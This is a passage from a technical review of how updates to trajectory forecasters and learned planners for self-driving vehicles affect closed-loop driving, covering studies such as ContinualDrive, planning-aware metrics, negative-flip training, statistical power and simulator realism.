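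### Changing the forecaster under two planners

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi and colleagues measured how much the forecaster affects each kind of planner. They took three learned forecasters (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot) and built a smaller version of each. MTR-Mini, for example, has 9.3 million parameters, compared with 65.2 million for MTR. They added a kinematic forecaster, which extends an agent's current motion and ignores the road, and an oracle, which supplies the recorded future. The contingency planner was the one with merged corridors.

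The team trained the learned forecasters on four datasets other than nuPlan, then ran every combination in 50 nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds each. They selected scenes in which the vehicle and another agent were on course to reach the same point within three seconds of each other, including merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene with an at-fault collision scores 0.

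| Forecaster | minADE while driving (m) | Likeliest path: collisions | Likeliest path: score | Contingency: collisions | Contingency: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
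| AutoBot | 1.07 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic (one path / six paths) | 2.93 / 1.52 | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of forecaster. With MTR as the forecaster, switching from the likeliest-path planner to the contingency planner raised the score by 0.12. Keeping the likeliest-path planner and giving it perfect forecasts raised the score by only 0.05, and the vehicle still collided in six of the 50 scenes.

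With the contingency planner, the vehicle drove better using MTR-Mini than using any other forecaster except the oracle, although both Wayformer models had lower forecast errors. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that larger models may overfit to open-loop benchmarks. They also write that MTR-Mini "consistently outperforms" MTR, which is too strong. MTR-Mini had collisions in one scene and MTR in four, but with the likeliest-path planner the two had the same score and MTR-Mini had two more collisions. It is safer to conclude that removing 86% of the parameters did no measurable harm to the driving. A developer should therefore be reluctant to release a larger forecaster just because its open-loop error is a few centimetres lower.

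The team also grouped the runs by forecast error and compared each run with the oracle's run in the same scene. With the contingency planner, driving quality didn't drop until the average error passed about 1.3 metres. An update that stays below this error can still be unsafe, because the figure describes typical results over many scenes. The late cut-in above causes a collision with an error of 0.6 metres. With the likeliest-path planner, driving didn't clearly get worse at any level of error, but it was poor even with accurate forecasts.

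### When other drivers react

The traffic in those 50 scenes replayed its recorded motion, so it did not react to the self-driving vehicle. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had already compared prediction accuracy with driving performance in SUMMIT, a simulator in which other agents react.

They tested eight forecasters, from a constant-velocity model to neural networks that use maps, with two planners. RVO is a simple planner that uses a single forecast to avoid collisions over a short time window. DESPOT searches many possible futures and accounts for uncertainty. Both planners controlled only the vehicle's speed, while a separate controller steered along a fixed route. They ran each forecaster in 50 scenarios per experiment and combined safety, comfort and efficiency into a driving score.

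The researchers measured each forecaster's displacement error on recorded scenes and again while its output was guiding the vehicle. With the RVO planner, error on the recordings had no significant relationship with driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, the vehicle appeared to drive better with forecasters that had larger errors on the recordings, a result the researchers dismiss as unrealistic. Error measured during driving was much more closely related to driving performance with both planners.

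Tran and colleagues call the cause a dynamics gap. As in the ramp example, the forecast changes how the vehicle drives, and other drivers respond, so each forecaster ends up predicting different traffic.

According to the paper, this gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving under RVO and 70.3% under DESPOT. The percentages come from changes in the correlation between error and driving performance, which would be −1 if lower error always meant better driving. Judging from the published figures, the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 under RVO and from about +0.65 to −0.51 under DESPOT. The percentages are not shares of a whole, because by the same measure, scoring several forecast paths instead of one removes 70% of the mismatch under RVO, which brings the total above 100%. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on eight forecasters.

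Other drivers' reactions may not explain the whole difference between the two errors either. In the study by Bouzidi and colleagues, MTR's minADE rose from 0.64 metres on the ordinary nuPlan validation data to 0.94 metres in simulation, even though no other agent could react. The simulated scenes were harder, and the vehicle may have reached positions that the human driver never did.

Tran and colleagues also found that a forecaster's speed can matter more than its accuracy. They ran DESPOT in real time and then with 30 times as much computing time per simulated second. These are some of the driving scores, where higher is better:

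| Forecaster | Time per forecast (s) | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN, a network that uses maps | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, driving was best with the constant-velocity forecaster because it left DESPOT more time to search. With enough time, driving was better with the LSTM. An update that makes forecasts more accurate but slower can therefore make driving worse, especially if the planner needs many forecasts for each plan.

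### Why the studies disagree about unstable forecasts

Bouzidi and colleagues measured instability as the distance between where two successive forecasts place an agent at the same future moment, divided by the agent's speed. The AutoBot models had instabilities of 5.46 and 6.13, against 2.61 to 3.18 for the other learned forecasters, and they had by far the lowest driving scores with the likeliest-path planner. The kinematic forecaster was the most stable, at about 1. Despite its large errors, it tied for the best driving score apart from the oracle's, but it also had the most collisions. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak relationship between stability and driving with either of their planners.

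The most likely reason is the design of the planners. When the likeliest path changes, Bouzidi's likeliest-path planner has to replace its whole plan, including the steering. Tran's planners, RVO and DESPOT, don't steer. RVO plans only a short way ahead, and DESPOT considers many futures at once, so a change in the ranking of those futures matters less to it. Bouzidi's experiment supports this explanation, because the contingency planner was much less sensitive to instability than the likeliest-path planner with the same forecasters, scenes and metric.

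The choice of forecasters may also contribute. Four of Tran's eight output only one path, so they can't alternate between "cuts in" and "stays". In Bouzidi's study, the link depends heavily on the two AutoBot models, which also had the least reliable probabilities. Some of the effect attributed to instability may therefore come from poor probabilities. The metrics are a less likely explanation, since both compare forecasts made one time step apart.

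Averages can also hide whether instability occurs at the moments when it matters. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows this in a simulated navigation task unrelated to driving. The planner reached its goal in 197 of 240 runs with the same level of noise in one important variable. In the failures the paper examines, the outcome depended on whether the noise reversed the estimate when the planner had to choose. In a cut-in, a reversal during the first 0.8 seconds can cause a collision, while one after the vehicle has matched the car's speed may only cause a jerk. A developer with a likeliest-path planner should therefore count reversals close to decisions, before and after an update.

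### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A planning-aware metric gives more weight to errors that are likely to change the vehicle's path. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, start from a planning cost *c*, whose weights they learn from recorded human driving. They then compute how strongly that cost responds to a small change in each agent's forecast position. This sensitivity determines the weight *w*<sub>a</sub> of agent *a* in the average over all agents *A*:

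$$\text{piADE}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}w_a\,\text{ADE}_a,\qquad w_a=1+\max(0,\;g_a-g_a^{\text{true}})$$

Here *g*<sub>a</sub> is the sensitivity at the forecast path and *g*<sub>a</sub><sup>true</sup> is the sensitivity at the real one. In a simulated head-on encounter, one forecast wrongly showed the other agent veering into the vehicle's path, and another showed it steering away. Both had an ADE of 0.075. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the first forecast, 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the real path, so the forecasts' weights are 1.33 and 1. The first forecast therefore scores a third worse than the second, although the paper gives the difference as 25%.

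This weighting has a serious weakness for anyone checking an update, because it raises the penalty only when the forecast is more dangerous than what actually happened. In the false cut-in above, the forecast path lies in front of the vehicle, so the weight goes up. In the missed cut-in, the forecast path lies in the next lane, so *g*<sub>a</sub> is below *g*<sub>a</sub><sup>true</sup> and the weight stays at 1. This is easy to change, because the method allows other weightings. Using the absolute difference between the two sensitivities would raise the weight for both mistakes.

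A more direct test runs the planner twice, once with the forecast and once with the true future, and compares the two plans. Ivanovic and Pavone reject this test because its result depends on the planner used. That is a good objection when researchers rank forecasters for general use, but an operator that runs a single planner wants to know how the forecaster works with that planner, so the dependence is an advantage.

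Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, base the weighting on the scene instead of the planning cost. A neural network estimates the probability *P*<sub>c</sub> that a scene is critical, and the score is

$$\text{Score}=P_c\cdot\text{spread}-(1-P_c)\cdot\text{ADE}$$

The spread measures how large an area the forecast paths cover. Suppose forecaster A has a spread of 0.35 and an error of 1.1 metres, and forecaster B has a spread of 0.06 and an error of 1.0 metres. In a critical scene with *P*<sub>c</sub> = 0.9, A scores higher, with 0.21 against −0.05 for B. In a quiet scene with *P*<sub>c</sub> = 0.1, A's score falls to −0.96 and B's to −0.89, so B ranks first.

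The team tested the score on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios with one planner and three forecasters. The score's correlation with driving performance was between +0.18 and +0.27. Lower error on standard displacement measures went with worse driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42 when the sign of the error was reversed so that higher meant more accurate.

Differences between scenes could explain that result. Each correlation compares different scenes driven with the same forecaster. Larger errors also went with more efficient driving, and fast traffic on an open road could produce both without the errors improving the driving. Because the correlations compare scenes rather than forecasters, the experiment provides little evidence that the new score would identify the better of two versions. A correlation of 0.27 explains only about 7% of the variation in driving performance. Spread alone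 had a correlation of about −0.6 for two of the forecasters and +0.6 for the third, and a forecaster could increase its spread by adding implausible paths. The score may help to find scenes worth inspecting, but it is too weak a basis for deciding whether to release an update.

### When a more accurate forecaster makes driving worse

Engineers tune a planner while it runs with a particular forecaster, so its settings can come to compensate for that forecaster's errors. Suppose the old forecaster places merging cars 3 metres closer to the vehicle than they turn out to be. The vehicle brakes too early, so the engineers reduce the planner's safety margin from 5 metres to 2. The real gap still averages 5 metres. An update then removes the bias, and the real gap shrinks to the margin:

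| | Old forecaster, 2 m margin | New forecaster, 2 m margin | New forecaster, 5 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (m) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random error, standard deviation (m) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Root-mean-square error (m) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average real gap (m) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that the gap closes, without replanning | 0.6% | 16% | 0.6% |

The new forecaster is far more accurate, but it is dangerous until someone restores the margin.

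Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe a more stubborn problem, which they call a self-defeating improvement. One model gets better by its own measure, and a model that uses its output gets worse even after retraining. They identify several causes, and each has a plausible counterpart in driving:

| Cause | Possible example in a forecaster and planner |
|---|---|
| The first model's score rewards errors that matter little to the second | Forecasts improve for distant cars and get worse for cars about to cut in |
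| The second model is too simple to use the better input | More honest probabilities are closer together, so a likeliest-path planner keeps switching plans |
| The second model has too little data to learn the new input | A learned planner retrains on only a few dozen rare merges |
| Errors in two models used to cancel out | The tracker underestimates speeds, the old forecaster's paths were too long, and the new one's are not |

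Wu and colleagues showed the effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. One model estimates disparity, the shift between the two images, which software uses to calculate distance. A new version of this model lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but after retraining, the accuracy of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a 100-point scale. The new version was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

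The same detector design's accuracy fell further on pedestrians, from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres. When the researchers also removed distant pedestrians from the detector's training data, the new disparity model raised its accuracy from 30.53 to 34.20. In that case, the developers could keep the better disparity model by changing how they trained the detector.

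Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, provide evidence from planning. They took planners that contain their own forecaster and replaced its output with perfect forecasts or with none. The scores run from 0 to 100. They come from 1,118 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenarios and 80 difficult ones, with reacting traffic:

| Planner | Forecasts | Ordinary scenarios | Difficult scenarios |
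|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | Its own | 68.23 | 37.27 |
| DTPP | Perfect | 64.04 | 25.12 |
| DTPP | None | 54.81 | 21.72 |
| DIPP | Its own | 77.65 | 21.25 |
| DIPP | Perfect | 79.02 | 12.90 |
| DIPP | None | 56.86 | 13.07 |

In one scene, DTPP hit a crossing pedestrian when given perfect forecasts but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones. A mismatch between the perfect forecasts and DTPP's learned cost function could explain this, since the cost function normally works with DTPP's own forecasts and the experiment changed only the forecasts.

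Distelzweig and colleagues suggest a different cause: the planners have too few good paths to choose from. Giving a rule-based planner more varied candidate paths raised its score on the difficult scenarios from 41.88 to 63.66. Perfect forecasts improved DTPP's results for collisions and time to collision on those scenarios, so the drop in its score must have come from other parts of the score, such as progress. The experiment shows that these planners make poor use of better forecasts, but it can't separate the effect of mismatch from that of a shortage of good paths.

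None of these experiments followed a forecaster through successive updates. Li and colleagues tested sequences of updates in closed loop, but only for planners. A developer can check for a mismatch between forecaster and planner by running the old and new forecasters with the current planner, then the new forecaster with a retuned planner. If the new forecaster drives well only with the retuned planner, the two must be released together. If it leads to worse driving with both planners, the old forecaster should stay in service, even if its displacement error is higher.

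## Testing an update before release

Before releasing an update, a developer needs to know whether the vehicle drives at least as well with the new forecaster as with the deployed one, and in which situations it now fails. The developer can't determine either from average error on recorded traffic. In *ContinualDrive*, probably the most complete experiment so far on updating driving models, half of the updated versions of one planner had lower average error than the deployed version, but all of them scored worse in simulated driving.

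### A procedure in seven steps

1. Store the deployed forecaster with its planner and settings, run it on every test, and compare each candidate with those results.
2. Set aside some groups of scenarios that no update ever trains on. Split the remaining data by recording, because neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical.
3. Run open-loop tests on thousands of recorded cases. They are cheap, and they expose a candidate whose errors have doubled or tripled.
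4. Drive both versions in simulation from the same starting scenes, with the planner that the vehicle will use.
5. List every pass-to-fail case and inspect it.
6. Repeat the training with other random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, and with the data in other orders.
7. Decide, using thresholds chosen before the tests.

Comparing every candidate with the same reference version keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. If a developer compares each candidate only with the previous one and accepts a loss of 1% of passes each time, the tenth candidate may have lost nearly 10% of the passes of the version in service.

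Testing both versions on the same starting scenes keeps differences in scene difficulty from affecting the comparison. This works best if the simulator gives the same result every time. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,048 simulations of their deployed planners, no score changed. If the simulator is less repeatable, the developer can run the deployed version twice on the same scenes to see how many results change by chance.

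### What ContinualDrive tested

Li and colleagues updated learned planners rather than separate forecasters. These planners take in tracked agents and a map and output the vehicle's own path. The team trained one of them, PlanTF (2 million parameters), and used the published weights for the other, Diffusion Planner (6 million parameters). The starting version of each planner stood in for the deployed model.

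The team divided nuPlan recordings into seven groups by scenario type, such as waiting for a pedestrian or driving near several vehicles. They trained each planner on one group after another, using 413,939 samples in total. They used an eighth group, high-speed driving, only for testing.

The group names describe their contents poorly. About 93% of the training samples in the group for following a lead vehicle had no lead vehicle, and all the training samples in the group for pick-up and drop-off areas came from car parks. A developer who sorts logs by automatic tags should check a sample by hand, because a good score on a mislabelled group is weak evidence of the skill the group is named after.

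The experiment compared four ways of training:

- full fine-tuning, which changes all parameters
- adapters, which are small added layers that train while the original network stays frozen
- adapters with replay
- adapters with a form of gradient projection

The researchers ran each method on each planner three times, for 24 core runs in total. For each pairing, two runs used the same group order with different seeds, and the third used the reverse order.

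The team ran closed-loop tests on a panel of 64 scenarios, each 20 seconds long, with eight from each group, or 56 without the high-speed group. A larger panel had 720 scenarios, or 630 without the high-speed group. Besides the nuPlan driving score, the team recorded a pass for each scenario in which the vehicle caused no collision, stayed on the drivable area, drove in the correct direction and made at least a fifth of the expected progress.

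No published study appears to have updated a forecaster in sequence and tested each version by driving with the same fixed planner. Li and colleagues reviewed research on updating forecasters and noted that these studies score predictions against recorded trajectories. Schischka and colleagues came close with their closed-loop test of OMEN, but the model they updated also planned the path. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) trains forecasters in closed loop, but it is about the training method rather than successive updates.

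The procedure also applies to forecasters, but the amount of damage an update does may differ. A forecaster's errors affect driving only through the planner, which can compensate for some of them, as Bouzidi and colleagues found with their contingency planner. But a planner tuned to the old forecaster's errors can drive worse with a better forecaster.

### Lower error, worse driving

This table gives results from the first set of runs, in which other agents replayed their recorded motion. "Lost" cases went from pass to fail, and "gained" cases went from fail to pass.

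| Planner and training | Score, 56 cases | Lost / gained | Score, 630 cases | Passes of 630 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed | 0.528 | – | 0.551 | 384 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.310 | 239 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.434 | 329 |
| Adapters, replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.496 | 349 |
| Adapters, projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.482 | 348 |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed | 0.823 | – | 0.851 | 558 |
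| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 / 3 | 0.538 | 424 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 / 2 | 0.330 | 253 |
| Adapters, replay | 0.828 | 1 / 2 | 0.820 | 547 |
| Adapters, projection | 0.832 | 1 / 3 | 0.829 | 555 |

Li and colleagues found that none of the 24 core runs measurably beat the deployed version in closed loop. They calculated 96 intervals for the final change, covering both measures and two kinds of simulated traffic, and none lay entirely above zero. On the larger panel, every version they tested scored below the deployed one.

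The updated version had lower open-loop error than the deployed version in 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs. A release rule based on open-loop error would have approved all six updated versions, although each failed between 7 and 12 of the 32 cases that the deployed version passed. With replay, for instance, the average distance between PlanTF's path and the human driver's fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, but the driving score also fell, from 0.528 to 0.454.

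An update can also increase path error while improving driving. After PlanTF with adapters was trained on the "stationary" group, its path error on the 48 cases from other groups rose by 1.56 metres. Yet its driving score on those cases rose by 0.23, and it passed 13 more of them while still passing every case it had passed before.

Open-loop tests can still catch an update that makes a planner much worse. Diffusion Planner's path error rose from 2.98 metres to 8.37 after full fine-tuning and to 11.17 when only adapters were trained, and both versions drove badly. PlanTF's driving score also tended to fall more in runs where its error rose more. A developer can therefore reject an update because of its open-loop results, but shouldn't approve one on those results alone.

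A developer can bring a forecaster's open-loop test closer to real use by running the old and updated versions at every control cycle of a recording and counting how often each switches between likely paths. Scoring the first two seconds of each forecast separately also helps because, as *Rectify, Don't Regret* points out, the planner or controller acts on only the first part of a forecast before the vehicle observes the scene again.

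Training on one group after another caused much of the loss. Training on all seven groups shuffled together raised the score of fully fine-tuned PlanTF from 0.258 to 0.480 and that of Diffusion Planner with adapters from 0.318 to 0.822, but neither scored higher than its deployed version.

One possible reason is that the models had little to learn from the new data. Much of their original training data came from the same nuPlan collection as the groups. An operator entering a new city has more to gain. This explanation fits Diffusion Planner, which already passed 48 of the 56 cases. It is less convincing for PlanTF, which passed only 32 and had previously trained on just two of the seven groups.

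Some later runs came closer using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. Four of the 18 matched the deployed version or scored slightly above it. The largest gain was 0.022, which is too small to distinguish from chance on a panel of 56 cases.

### When the loss appears

For each group, the change from the deployed version to the final one has two parts: the change up to the moment when the planner has just learned the group, and the change during later training. Backward transfer measures only the later part. It averages over six groups, because no training follows the seventh. Averaged over all seven groups, the identity is therefore

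$$\Delta_{\text{final}}=\Delta_{\text{learned}}+\frac{6}{7}\,\text{BWT}$$

These are driving scores, so a negative value means a loss. Over the 12 PlanTF runs, the average change when learned was −0.130 and backward transfer was −0.007:

$$-0.130+\frac{6}{7}\times(-0.007)=-0.136$$

Li and colleagues report −0.135, and the difference is due to rounding. About 95% of the loss was already present right after PlanTF learned each group, so backward transfer did not capture that part.

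In the first set of runs, between 44% and 93% of this early loss came from training on the first group, depending on the method. PlanTF had already trained on that kind of data before deployment, so an update can do damage even when its data are similar to earlier training data.

The small backward transfer also hides losses and gains that nearly cancel out. Over the 12 runs, PlanTF's results on earlier groups changed after it had learned them in 233 of 576 comparisons, with 116 passes lost and 117 gained.

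### The "stationary" group and the limits of replay

Training on the "stationary" group caused most of the damage to Diffusion Planner. When the adapter-only version trained on this group last, its path error on the other six groups rose by 8.2 metres and its driving score fell by 0.47. The error rose by 9.3 metres when the group came first, and by 9.9 metres when it came fourth in an extra training order.

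In that extra order, average error rose from 3.9 metres to 12.6, and training on the next group brought it back down to 3.7. Every version that might go into service therefore needs its own test. Testing only the final version would have missed the rise, and an operator releasing each version in turn would have put the one with the 12.6-metre error on the road.

The amount of data doesn't explain the collapse, because another group was just as large and did far less harm. When the team gave every group 10,000 samples, the "stationary" group still added 3.9 metres of error on the other groups, about seven times as much as the next most harmful group in that run.

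Ordinary forgetting doesn't fully explain it either, because in the same equal-sized run, training on "stationary" raised the error on that group itself from 1.06 to 1.70 metres. The training recipe may be part of the cause. Diffusion Planner's published weights are a running average of the weights during training, and the team did not keep such an average during the updates. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that the same recipe didn't cause a collapse on the other groups.

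Replay, with 512 stored samples from each completed group, removed 98.8% of the damage when "stationary" came last. Its limits are just as important for a developer:

- The buffer was empty during the first group, so replay gave no protection when "stationary" came first. The team stored none of the deployed model's original training data. An operator that still has those data can fill the buffer before the update starts.
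- Replay did not protect the held-out group well. Diffusion Planner's path error on high-speed driving rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, although forgetting on the trained groups was only 0.32 metres. It still passed all eight high-speed simulations, while the version with adapters alone passed one.
- Replay may have worked largely by preventing change. The final version drove no measurably better than the unprotected planner had before it trained on "stationary". No method reduced the error on that group by more than 0.02 metres, so leaving the group out would have been about as good.

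When a candidate model's performance drops sharply, the developer can look for a batch of new data that caused the drop by retraining without each batch in turn. If a batch does harm and brings no benefit, the simplest remedy is to leave it out.

### Repeating over seeds and orders

A single training run can make a method look better than it is. With the groups in their original order, replay gave Diffusion Planner a driving score 0.51 higher than adapters alone did. With the order reversed, the difference was 0.01, because later training had undone the harm to the version trained without replay.

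Li and colleagues ranked the four methods by their final results on nine measures and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation between the two seeds averaged 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner. Between the original and reverse orders, it was only 0.41 for PlanTF and −0.03 for Diffusion Planner.

This seems to conflict with the task-order study of forecasters, which found that chance differences between repeats mattered more than order. However, that study measured how much the error on newly learned data varied, while *ContinualDrive* compared the final rankings of methods. *ContinualDrive* also used only two seeds, too few to measure the effect of chance well.

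Results on individual cases can vary even when rankings are stable. With the same method and order, changing the PlanTF seed changed whether the planner passed in 4 to 13 of the 56 cases. For Diffusion Planner, the range was 1 to 8. Some cases will therefore change from pass to fail after any retraining, even if the new data are harmless.

Repeating the training with different seeds shows whether the method is reliable, but the operator releases only one set of parameters. The final tests have to use exactly that set, since a model trained with another seed would fail in other places. An operator can't choose the order in which new cities supply data, but it can rerun its past updates in a different order to see whether the order affects the results. The 24 core runs took about 122 hours on a shared server, so repeated runs are practical for small models. With a large commercial model, a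 developer may manage only a few.

### Negative flips and how to train against them

The pass-to-fail count comes from research on image classification. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an image a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one doesn't. With *N* test images, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\text{number right before and wrong now}}{N}$$

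Better accuracy doesn't guarantee that an update will break few cases. In one experiment, two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting parameters were both 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one copy with the other breaks 5.2% of cases without changing average accuracy.

Yan and colleagues proposed training the new model to stay close to the old one mainly where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

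$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i\big[\alpha+\beta\,c_i\big]\,D_i$$

Here *D*<sub>i</sub> is the distance between the two models' outputs for example *i*, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. The setting *α* controls how closely the new model follows the old one in general, and *β* controls how closely it follows the old model's correct answers. With *β* = 0, this is ordinary distillation, which trains the new model to copy the old model's mistakes as closely as its correct answers.

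On ImageNet, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving more weight to examples that the old model got right left 5.72% negative flips on ImageNet and made them more frequent on a second dataset.

To apply this to a forecaster, a developer must define "right". They could count a deployed model's forecast as right if its most probable path ended within 2 metres of the true endpoint, and penalise changes to those forecasts. Some replay methods, such as DER, already train a forecaster to match its earlier outputs, but DER does so whether or not those outputs were accurate. Yan and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the benefit for forecasters is unproven.

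Research on negative flips has since spread to language processing and image retrieval, as the works cited in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) show. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to updates that make a model less robust. Similarly, an update to a self-driving vehicle can reduce its safety margin without changing a test result. If the closest gap to another car shrinks from 3 metres to 0.3, the case still counts as a pass, but a slightly faster car would now cause a collision. The developer should therefore record the smallest gap in each case as well as whether it passed.

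### How many cases are enough

Suppose an update loses nine cases and gains one. An exact McNemar test calculates how surprising that would be if losses and gains were equally likely. Cases with the same result under both versions don't count, because they say nothing about the direction of change. The other ten are like ten tosses of a fair coin, and the test adds up the chances of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction:

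$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}}=\frac{22}{1{,}024}\approx 0.02$$

So chance alone would produce such an uneven result about 2% of the time. By the same calculation, PlanTF's 19 losses and 4 gains after full fine-tuning are strong evidence of harm (*p* = 0.003), while its 9 losses and 5 gains with replay are weak evidence (*p* = 0.42).

The test compares the number of losses with the number of gains but does not measure how serious they are. Nine losses and nine gains give *p* = 1, even though the update has introduced nine new failures. No number of smoother lane changes would make up for a collision with a pedestrian whom the deployed version avoided.

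A small panel of test cases can easily miss real harm. Suppose an update breaks 5% of all cases and fixes none. A McNemar test then needs at least six broken cases to bring *p* below 0.05. A panel of 56 cases would contain 2.8 broken cases on average, and the chance of six or more is only about 6%. A panel of 630 would contain 31.5 on average, so the test would almost certainly detect the harm.

Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Li and colleagues calculated that their 56 cases had 80% power only for changes in driving score of about 0.17 or more for PlanTF and 0.14 or more for Diffusion Planner. Detecting a change of 0.05 with the same power would take about 90 cases per group for PlanTF and 63 for Diffusion Planner, instead of eight. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect 3.4 times smaller for PlanTF takes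 about 3.4² ≈ 11.6 times as many cases.

Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.005 higher than the deployed version on a set of 56 cases, but 0.031 lower on a set of 630. The team gives no uncertainty interval for the larger set, but if scores vary as much there as on the smaller one, the 0.031 drop is large enough to reflect a real decline.

For dangerous failures, the developer wants an upper limit on how often they occur. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

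$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials with no failures, and about 1 in 19 after 56 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the developer needs roughly 4,750 trials in total to reach a limit of 1 in 1,000.

The limit assumes that the trials are independent, and simulated cases often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 100 recordings, 30 from each, and the results within a recording have a correlation of 0.1. They carry about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 770 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 1 in 260. Small variations on one merge add even less information. The limit also applies only to the kind of scenario the developer sampled, so it isn't a failure rate per mile.

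### Is simulated traffic realistic enough?

A closed-loop test is arguably reliable only if its simulated traffic is realistic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, states that a simulation with replayed traffic "quickly diverges" when the vehicle departs from the recording.

The alternative in nuPlan is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. These cars follow the centre of their lane, so they can brake for the self-driving vehicle but can't move aside. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react, because the developers found their behaviour too hard to model. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) adds that the formula can make surrounding cars behave unnaturally.

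*nuPlan-R* (2025) measured how much this matters by replacing the formula with a learned traffic model. The driving scores here run from 0 to 100:

| Who drives the vehicle | Random scenarios: formula | Random scenarios: learned | Hard scenarios: formula | Hard scenarios: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
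| Rule-based planner | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |

The human's recorded path worked well in the original traffic, so its low scores with the formula suggest that the simulated cars often strayed from what real drivers did. Changing the traffic also widened Diffusion Planner's lead over the rule-based planner on the hard scenarios, from 6.6 points to 18.2. That shift is larger than many of the differences a developer hopes to detect between versions.

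Learned traffic will hide the effects of a bad forecast if the simulated cars avoid conflicts more readily than real drivers do. In one *nuPlan-R* example, a simulated car changes its turning path to avoid a conflict, as real drivers often do.

Both versions are tested in the same simulator, so many of its errors cancel in the comparison if the two drive in similar ways. They do not cancel when an error favours one version. If an update causes needless braking, for example, a replayed car that cannot react may hit the vehicle from behind, and a pass rule that counts only at-fault collisions may leave out the collision.

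It is better to run the comparison with several kinds of traffic. Li and colleagues used both replay and the formula, and the two gave the same result (better, worse or no detectable change) in 36 of 48 comparisons. When the results agree, they are less likely to come from a quirk of one traffic model. Engineers should inspect the cases where they differ or reproduce them on a test track.

An operator also has evidence from its deployed version's drives on real roads, which academic researchers lack. It can recreate some of those drives in the simulator and check whether the outcomes match what happened on the road. This tests the simulator on what the deployed version did, but not on what a new version might do differently. Simulation is therefore more reliable for finding faults in an update than for proving that the update has none.

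### Setting the release threshold

Operators need an absolute threshold as well as a comparison with the deployed version. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes such a threshold. Waymo simulates each candidate release on a set of scenarios, measures collisions and serious injuries, and compares the totals with acceptance criteria. Waymo also reports which scenarios it carried over from earlier releases and which it created for new operating conditions.

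Regulation also points towards an absolute threshold. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. An update could meet that standard and still put passengers at more risk than the version it replaces, so the developer should apply both an absolute threshold and one relative to the previous version.

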